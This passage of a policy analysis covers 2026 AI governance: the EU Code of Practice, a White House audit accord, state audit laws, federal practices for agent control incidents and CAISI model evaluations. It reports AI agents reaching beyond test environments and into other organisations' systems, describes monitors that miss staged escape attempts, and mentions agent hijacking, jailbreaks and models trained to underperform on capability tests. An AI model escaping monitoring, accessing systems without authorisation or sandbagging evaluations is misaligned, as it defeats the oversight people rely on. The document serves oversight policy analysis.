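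This flexibility may keep the Code from becoming obsolete, which interface considers a risk of overly specific rules. But it also makes compliance harder to check than it would be under a fixed standard. The Code doesn't specify whether a method joins the state of the art when researchers first publish it, when others reproduce it or when a leading company adopts it, so two competent assessors could easily disagree. Signatories must at least record why they chose a particular method, which lets the AI Office examine their reasoning.

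The Code sets a looser standard for safeguards than for tests. Safeguards must be "appropriate", and a company can meet that standard by following best practice, which depends on what developers accept. If every developer relaxed its safeguards, best practice could weaken too. A company would still have to show that its safeguards were robust enough to keep the risk acceptable, but by its own criteria.

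The security requirements depend even more explicitly on a moving baseline. The Code does not require signatories to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little, but it means that releasing a powerful open model can remove the duty for many weaker ones.

The chairs wanted the Commission to review the Code regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. They also asked the AI Office to publish guidance between reviews. Such guidance could list the methods that counted as state-of-the-art on a given date, so that companies and assessors could work from the same list.

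### Who has signed

The European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties. Many of the other signatories are smaller companies, such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. The safety chapter doesn't yet apply to companies without a model that poses systemic risk, so their signatures have little practical effect on safety.

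Meta isn't on the list. It announced in July 2025 that it would not sign (PYMNTS, *European Commission Provides Guidelines for Complying With AI Act*, 2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, aren't on it either.

Signing the Code could make a noticeable difference for Mistral AI, which had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul when SaferAI did its study. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, it must write a framework under the Code and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It has to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the AI Office might receive a framework that the public never sees.

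### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the AI Office's powers, which include requesting technical documents, evaluating models, demanding corrections and issuing fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than the maximum for a violation of SB 53.

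The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

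The number of companies that received safety questions is unclear. Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. Mondaq's more detailed account links that number to questions about copyright and training data instead. Mondaq also wrote that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had reportedly confirmed that some of the most advanced developers were among the recipients. The Commission hasn't named them, and receiving a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

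The safety questions are especially relevant to the Code because a company can partly avoid some of its duties, including outside evaluation and monitoring after release, by claiming that its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. If the AI Office asked for the evidence behind such claims, it could check whether the benchmarks were saturated and how well the company had assessed the reference model.

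Incidents involving AI agents have added to the pressure. On 11 September, in response to a journalist's question about the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before.

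The AI Office has also set up complaint and whistleblower channels and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler. The chairs had called for a whistleblower channel in 2025, and for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, arguing that it needed many more highly qualified people. It will need them to judge whether a company's tests were state-of-the-art or its risk tiers too lenient, since the Code leaves both questions open. If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model under Article 92 of the act.

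## The 2026 White House accord and the criteria its auditors would need

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In the one-page agreement, the companies promised to have outsiders check their safety controls. All of them except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had signed in 2023 but did not sign the accord, although Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among those at the meeting.

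The companies largely wrote the promises themselves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the leaders had drafted a list of principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty or penalty. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press).

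### Four layers of control

Each company promised four layers of controls and audits. The table follows the wording in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, which reproduces most of the text.

| Layer | What each company promised | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways | What makes a control "robust" |
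| Internal team | Ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems | The team's size, powers and distance from the people who build the models |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Who qualifies, what "independent" means, which methods to use and who sees the report |
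| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work, receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems | What the directors must do about a serious finding |

The clause about hacking was clearly a response to incidents the companies had disclosed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that three signatories had reported their models reaching beyond their test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

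An assessor could easily check whether a company has an internal team, a contract with an auditor and a board committee. It's much harder to check whether they do any good, because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If Larkfield intends its monitoring software to catch half of its models' escape attempts, and it does, an auditor could truthfully report that the software works as intended. The accord doesn't require anyone outside the company to judge whether half is enough.

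The accord also doesn't require the companies to publish anything. In 2023 they promised to publish test results, which gave Wang and colleagues something to score. The National Law Review points out that the public may now have to rely on the companies' own statements that they passed.

The accord's promise of an outside check still goes beyond what some signatories had already committed to. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, requires outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances, while the accord's promise has no such conditions.

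### The deadlines added in December

The accord had no deadlines. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* Members of the force met the six signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it owns. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates that the White House announced after the meeting.

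| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

These dates make the accord easier to check, since a company either has or hasn't hired an auditor by the end of the year. Oddly, though, the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they would need. If an auditor spends that month helping its client write the standards, it will later be judging its own work. The word "internal" also suggests that each company may write its own standards, so there could be six sets.

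The auditor's job also seems to have changed. In September it was to assess whether controls worked, and in December it was to "monitor model safety". Someone who watches a model day to day is part of the company's controls, so a different outsider should check whether that person does the job well.

### How audits work in other fields

A financial audit starts with criteria, which are the published accounting standards the company must follow in preparing its accounts. Neither the company nor its auditor can change these standards to suit the result. The company and auditor then agree on the scope, meaning the businesses and period the audit covers. The auditor collects evidence, for example by tracing a sample of sales back to invoices and asking the bank to confirm a balance. Finally, the auditor gives an opinion in a standard form. The opinion can be clean, contain exceptions or be adverse,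 and an auditor who couldn't get enough evidence can decline to give one.

Published standards make a short audit opinion useful to a stranger. An investor who reads a clean opinion hasn't seen the invoices, but knows roughly what the auditor compared the accounts with. A reader would learn much less from a clean opinion on an AI company's controls, because there are no equivalent standards to compare them with.

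Auditors' independence and competence also need definitions. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that without them, two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and could profit from the stricter requirements she recommends, but her argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A firm that helped design the controls it is auditing has a reason not to find fault with them. If the client keeps a major risk out of scope, customers may mistake a narrow report for approval of the whole system.

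Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before starting, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to outside quality review. She also distinguishes two kinds of expertise that the accord treats as interchangeable when it asks for an "auditor or evaluator". Technical evaluators know how models behave and how attackers work, while auditors know how to examine procedures and records. Neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job. In one recent attempt to combine them, the accountants' body AICPA and a company called AIUC paired a common type of security controls audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

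### Two clean reports on Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield has software that monitors its AI agents during training and testing and raises an alert when an agent tries to reach an outside computer system. Larkfield's written procedure requires staff to review alerts within 24 hours. Two fictional firms, Ashby and Brandt, audit this monitoring.

| | Ashby | Brandt |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Staff review at least 95% of alerts within 24 hours | The software detects at least 80% of attempts to reach an outside system |
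| Scope | All training runs from January to June | Cyber tests during one week in June |
| Evidence | A random sample of 60 alerts, of which staff reviewed 58 on time | 50 staged attempts, of which the software detected 42 |
| Result | 96.7%, pass | 84%, pass |
| Opinion | Monitoring is operating as intended | Monitoring is operating as intended |

Both firms are honest and their opinions are accurate. But Ashby looked only at alerts, so it could not tell how many attempts the software had missed, and Brandt never checked whether anyone read the alerts. Their combined evidence is rather worrying, because the software missed about one staged attempt in six, and when it catches an agent, a day may pass before a person looks at the alert.

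The pass marks matter as much as the choice of test. If Brandt had required 90 per cent detection, Larkfield would have failed on the same evidence. Even the 80 per cent mark is ambiguous, because with only 50 attempts the result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 71 to 92 per cent. Larkfield would not have met a criterion that required strong evidence of a true rate above 80 per cent. At the same rate of detection, Brandt would have needed a few hundred staged attempts to get that evidence.

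Larkfield could also ask both firms what they plan to test and hire the one whose test it expects to pass. Under the accord, it could then announce that an independent auditor had found that its monitoring was operating as intended, without publishing the criterion, the scope or the evidence.

### Attempts to fill the gaps

Several state and federal documents provide part of what Ashby and Brandt would need. The last column shows that each does little to establish what counts as passing.

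| Document | Who audits | Subject of the audit | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, undefined | The company's controls, monitoring and detection | They work as the company intended |
| Illinois SB 315 | A qualified third party with no financial interest in the developer | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Compliance with that framework |
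| California SB 813 | Verification bodies that the state certifies | AI systems and models, on a voluntary basis | Not set; working groups will help identify standards |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors on a state register | Compliance with state law | Whatever the relevant law requires |
| Ten federal practices, October 2026 | Independent external auditors, with no stated qualifications | Mainly controls on AI agents during training and evaluation | No overall pass mark, but some yes-or-no checks |
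| California's proposals, November 2026 | Independent testers and verifiers | Models during training, development and deployment | A baseline that the state would set |

#### Illinois SB 315

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), or on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay as time to build the necessary expertise.

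The act goes well beyond the accord on publication and penalties. According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the company must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted report within 30 days, and send both to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The act also has rules on the auditor's access and on record keeping, as described in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

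However, the auditor checks the company against the company's own framework. California's SB 53 has the same weakness, and using a professional auditor doesn't remove it. An auditor of OpenAI in February 2026 could have given a clean opinion by accepting the company's reading of its disputed rule. The published report would still help outsiders see whether a framework was undemanding, unless the company redacted the relevant parts.

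#### California's verifiers and auditors

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 deal mainly with who may assess AI. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813*. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, which must have appropriate expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

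The same summer, METR investigated the behaviour of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and its investigation shows why independence is hard to define. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR analysed the incident with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

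None of this shows that METR went easy on OpenAI. Its findings embarrassed the company, and an investigator who has to read an enormous volume of agent messages needs a capable model to help. But a rule that only bans owning shares in the client wouldn't cover free computing, and a ban on all help from the client might have made the investigation unaffordable. There is also a technical problem, since a model might overlook the same things as closely related models. California has until 1 January 2028 to certify its first verification bodies, so it has some time to decide which ties between auditors and clients to allow.

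#### Ten practices for incidents with AI agents

On 16 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten practices for organisations that train or test AI agents on long tasks with little supervision. These practices come closest to giving an auditor something concrete to check under the accord's clause on hacking. According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, they cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

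The agencies first defined a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions compromise the operator's limits on the task or means of oversight. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. If a criminal hides an instruction in a web page and Larkfield's agent reads it and transfers money, that isn't a control incident, because an adversary gave the instruction. It is one if the agent decides on the transfer by itself. Two companies reporting incident counts need to use the same definition, or the one with the narrower definition will look safer.

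Many of the practices would work well as audit criteria. An auditor could check that agents cannot reach the monitoring logs, that the company has written down each agent's permitted scope, and that its monitoring covers the host computer and the network as well as the model. After an incident, the company should rebuild from verified copies and confirm that its improved controls would have caught the agent, for example by replaying the agent's actions. Investigators should cross-check key facts using models from a different family than the one involved.

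Applying the practices to Larkfield would expose the gap between Ashby's and Brandt's reports. The agencies want organisations to be able to block or stop an agent rapidly, and to shut down affected runs automatically. A 24-hour wait for a human reviewer would look poor against that standard, although the agencies give no time limit for "rapidly". They also tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, so a monitor that misses one attempt in six is hard to defend.

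Other practices leave the decision to the company, which should start or resume a run only when its leaders are satisfied with the risk. The decision therefore depends on how much risk those leaders will accept. The practices are voluntary, and the agencies didn't write them as compliance guidance. The law firm still expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, which could matter in court even if no regulator adopts them.

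#### A baseline set by the state

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations on 18 November under which companies would no longer choose the criteria. According to Random Lengths News, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would also need verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI systems to design their successors.

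Four experts advised on the report, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office. The recommendations aren't law, and no one has written the baseline yet. If California wrote a baseline requiring monitoring to detect, for example, 95 per cent of staged escapes and trigger an automatic shutdown, Ashby and Brandt would have to run much the same test and Larkfield would fail it. The two firms could carry on as before if the baseline required only "effective" monitoring.

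### Flexibility and its critics

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the accord's flexibility as a strength. It argues that AI changes quickly and detailed rules tend to harm innovation, so a company should instead have to show a knowledgeable outsider that its own procedures are sound. The outsider may find a flaw before anyone gets hurt. Companies can choose an auditor without a government licence, which also avoids the usual problems of licensing. If something goes wrong, the records should help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest accident.

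Public promises could also have legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that breaks one. The National Law Review suggests that a requirement for effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than a rule about how to build a model.

As with SB 53, this is a better case for letting companies choose their safeguards than for leaving the criteria unpublished. Larkfield could change its software every month and still tell the public what detection rate it aims for. Cato claims that the audits would assure the public that companies are following "the highest standards of care", but an auditor who checks only whether controls work as intended can't provide that assurance if the company set modest goals for them.

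Cato asks who decides whether controls are "robust", and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. It worries that vague promises give the government too much freedom to punish companies it dislikes, and it cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as an example of how officials could abuse that freedom. Because a company can't easily prove that it kept a promise to be robust, clear criteria would protect the companies as well as the public. Cato also notes that a future frontier developer that never signed would face no obvious consequence for ignoring the accord, and that smaller companies had no say in it.

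The critics' deeper objection is to the incentives. A company that releases a model early gets the revenue, while much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. A better audit wouldn't remove the pressure to release, and a company that hires its own auditor can replace one that causes trouble. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, also doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith, given the recent hacking incidents.

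Supporters could answer that companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, yet people still find financial audits useful. They could add that directors would find it awkward to ignore a written warning to a board committee, and that the warning might later help someone sue them. Both replies have some force, but they depend on law. Financial auditors work to outside standards and can face penalties for bad work, and a warning to the board is most useful to a plaintiff if directors have a legal duty they could have breached.

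The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, but Trump promised on the same day that the government wouldn't support calls for "guardrails". Even a government that wanted to set the criteria would need people who could test frontier models well enough to know what pass mark is reasonable, and that depends partly on CAISSI's capacity.

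## US government tests of model capability

A civilian US centre within NIST, now called CAISSI, has run frontier models through benchmarks and published comparisons between them, which outsiders could read and dispute. In June 2026 President Trump ordered security agencies to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Outsiders can't see this test, and the centre has since stopped publishing assessments.

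### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, including the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. NIST has only a consulting role.

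Suppose Larkfield is developing a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Under the order, it can ask the government whether the model is covered. The agencies test the model, and the NSA director decides whether it is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. If it is, Larkfield can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". These partners, chosen by Larkfield and the government together, get the model before the public does, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days. An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window for government access, according to Tom's Hardware.

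Larkfield can refuse at every step, because the order doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. If it takes part, it has no right to an explanation, since the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that developers may not know beforehand whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public can't comment on the criteria as it usually can on federal standards. The firm also expects that companies could become afraid to stay out of the voluntary scheme if many others join.

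The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall below it even if it could help a beginner produce a dangerous biological virus. A company's own label doesn't determine whether a model meets the threshold, so OpenAI's designation of GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" doesn't establish that the NSA considers it covered.

The agencies had until 1 August to define the term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A White House official then confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would attend a meeting about it, but did not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also wouldn't disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is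 done*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

The government was already influencing releases by then. The policy consultant Michelle De Mooy describes an informal process that ran for the eight weeks after the order, without published criteria or timelines. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) lists a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes the export control order as a demand that Anthropic cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer may legally decline to show its model to the NSA, but it could reasonably wonder what else the government might do.

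### What a secret test protects

Keeping a test secret stops models from learning the answers in training. For a cyber test, secrecy also keeps attackers from using any software flaws it contains, and keeps developers from training a model to fail just enough questions to avoid being classed as covered.

These are good reasons to hide the questions, but much weaker reasons to hide the threshold, the time limits or the outcome. De Mooy compares the order with export controls, under which the government published thresholds such as the length of an encryption key and kept its assessment methods classified. She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that lead to review and the standard of evidence, and to report each year how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. She would also let a developer release its model by default when the time runs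 out. If the government objected, the developer would get written reasons and could appeal.

The comparison with encryption isn't perfect, because anyone can check the length of a product's key, but Larkfield can't run the classified benchmark. A threshold of "60 per cent on the classified benchmark" would therefore be useless to it. The NSA could instead use a named model as the capability baseline, for example "at least as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos Preview", without revealing any of the benchmark's questions. Larkfield could then compare its own model with Mythos Preview's published results and make a decent guess at whether it meets the threshold.

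A threshold based on computing power would be even easier to apply, since a company knows how much it will use before it starts training. De Mooy would use one only as a first screen, because a company can stay just under the threshold and cheap additional training can change what a model can do.

The biggest problem with secrecy is that outsiders can't detect a mistake or a favour. If the NSA designates Larkfield's model but not a similar one from Morrow, Larkfield can't show that the government treated them differently. Outsiders also wouldn't notice if the threshold changed. About 100 organisations had early access to models by August, according to De Mooy, and the criteria for choosing them were also unpublished. That gives companies a commercial reason to be on good terms with the people who choose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026)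 argues more generally that people shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith".

NIST's civilian work suggests that a test can be public while its questions stay secret. In July 2026, for example, NIST launched a programme to grade models on withheld data. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, calls it the AI Technology Evaluation, and NIST describes it as a "sequestered" testbed for researchers.

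CAISSI and Scale AI took a similar approach with DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have both harmless and harmful uses. Experts chose the questions, evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them, and the data is not public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 models. They were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use, and they were no more likely to answer when the benefit was high and the risk low.

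Outsiders haven't seen DualChem, but they know its subject, size and results. They have to trust the scoring by Scale, which also builds tests for private companies. It's also hard to know whether 67 per cent is alarming without human scores to compare it with. The best models add little if a chemist would get 90 per cent and a beginner with a search engine 60, but they might add a lot if the beginner would get 20.

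### DeepSeek and its American comparators

CAISSI, then called CAISI, published a large comparison of Chinese and American models on 30 September 2025, after Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. It tested three Chinese models (DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The table gives the main results from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

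| Subject | DeepSeek model | American comparator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | V3.1 | The best American model | American model ahead on almost every benchmark; solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Cost | V3.1 | One model with similar performance | American model 35% cheaper on average across 13 benchmarks |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 | American frontier models | DeepSeek agents 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions |
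| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 | American reference models | DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, American models 8% |

Hijacking means hiding instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent abandons the user's task. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards.

The American model used for comparison changes from row to row. This is sensible, since finding out who is ahead requires the strongest model, while comparing prices requires a similar one. But a buyer has to choose a specific model, and to learn whether GPT-5-mini was better, cheaper and safer than V3.1, they would need all the results for that pair. The phrase "over 20% more tasks" is also ambiguous. If DeepSeek's model solved 50 of 100 tasks, the American one could have solved a little over 60 or a little over 70, depending on whether the figure is relative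 or in percentage points.

The presentation was also openly political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. This is a reason to look carefully at which models were chosen for comparison, though it doesn't make the scores wrong.

The centre's next major report on DeepSeek covered V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026. CAISI (2026) published these scores, in per cent.

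| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32, estimated from a subset |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
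| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI calculated the overall score with a method from school testing called item response theory. It assumes that each model has one level of ability, θ, and each task one level of difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

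p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task when its ability (θ) equals the task's difficulty (δ), and the chance rises as ability exceeds difficulty. CAISI estimates θ and δ by finding the values that best fit all the results, with equal weight for each of the five subjects. It then puts ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4, so its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as good. GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 would solve half the time. V4's lead of 51 points over GPT-5.4 mini is about the size of the combined margin of error, so CAISI reasonably called those two models similar.

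DeepSeek V4 scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Both could be reporting their scores honestly, because DeepSeek chose benchmarks on which its model did well and CAISI used others, including some that weren't public.

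V4 was five points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 16 behind on the secret PortBench. Memorising the public tests would produce this pattern, but PortBench may simply be better at separating strong models, since Opus 4.6 was itself two points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 18 behind on the secret one. PortBench is still the better evidence of V4's ability, but the difference between the two tests doesn't establish why DeepSeek's figures were higher.

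A single figure for the lag also leaves out large differences between subjects. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but did much worse on cyber tasks and abstract reasoning. The formula assumes that the same tasks are hard for all models, which is clearly a simplification here. Someone who cares mostly about mathematics would consider V4 nearly level with the best American models, while someone worried about cyberattacks would consider it further behind than the average suggests.

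The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI probably had a political agenda. CAISI's report depicted a widening gap between the US and China, whereas an index by the company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant one. CAISI's best defence is that it committed to its nine benchmarks before seeing the results, and had described five of them in its 2025 report. That rules out picking tests after the fact to embarrass DeepSeek. But committing early doesn't justify giving five subjects equal weight, and a different choice could well produce a different trend.

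The cost comparison is some evidence against the charge of bias, because CAISI had found DeepSeek more expensive in 2025 and reported the opposite seven months later. For the later comparison, it excluded American models that were significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or significantly more expensive per token, the unit of text by which developers charge. This left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. These figures cover only tasks that both models solved, so a buyer whose model often fails and has to try again would pay more.

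CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model that Z.ai, another Chinese company, released in June 2026. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The lag was therefore about six months overall and about four months in cyber ability.

The safeguards in that report were harder to compare fairly. CAISI tested the American models through the cloud, with the protections their developers provide to the public. It ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, on its own servers, and warned that Z.ai's online service might give different results. This setup is a fair test of what criminals could do with a downloaded copy, although they could also remove the remaining safeguards, but it is less suited to judging whether Z.ai's service is less safe than OpenAI's.

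### Why the centre stopped publishing

Days after Trump signed the June order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to play a bigger part in testing, and some officials thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. In May, the White House had also told CAISI to take down its announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. Companies including OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's power. CAISI continued to test models internally.

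The halt wasn't complete at first. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI must have finished it at least five weeks after the order. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and in November the AP wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre still publishes guidance on testing, such as the draft on uplift that NIST released later that month, but no longer publishes results for named models.

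Security is a plausible reason for some of this, because a detailed report on which model writes the best exploits could help a criminal choose one. That reason is less convincing for DeepSeek's cost per task or its mathematics scores. Waiting for the new framework would justify a two-month pause, but the administration finished the framework in August.

The centre was also poorly placed to resist. Collin Burns lost his job as director after four days in April because of his ties to Anthropic, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, Straight Arrow News reported. The head of NIST has been filling in. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please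 the industry, while others expect the arrangement to bring the centre more attention and money.

A smaller public role for CAISI leaves outsiders more dependent on what companies choose to report. DeepSeek claimed to be about two months behind, while CAISI published a reasoned estimate of eight months. Without CAISI's report, a buyer would have had only DeepSeek's figures and whatever private evaluators had measured. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord won't replace such reports, because they are supposed to check a company's controls, not compare its model with competing ones.

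### People as the baseline

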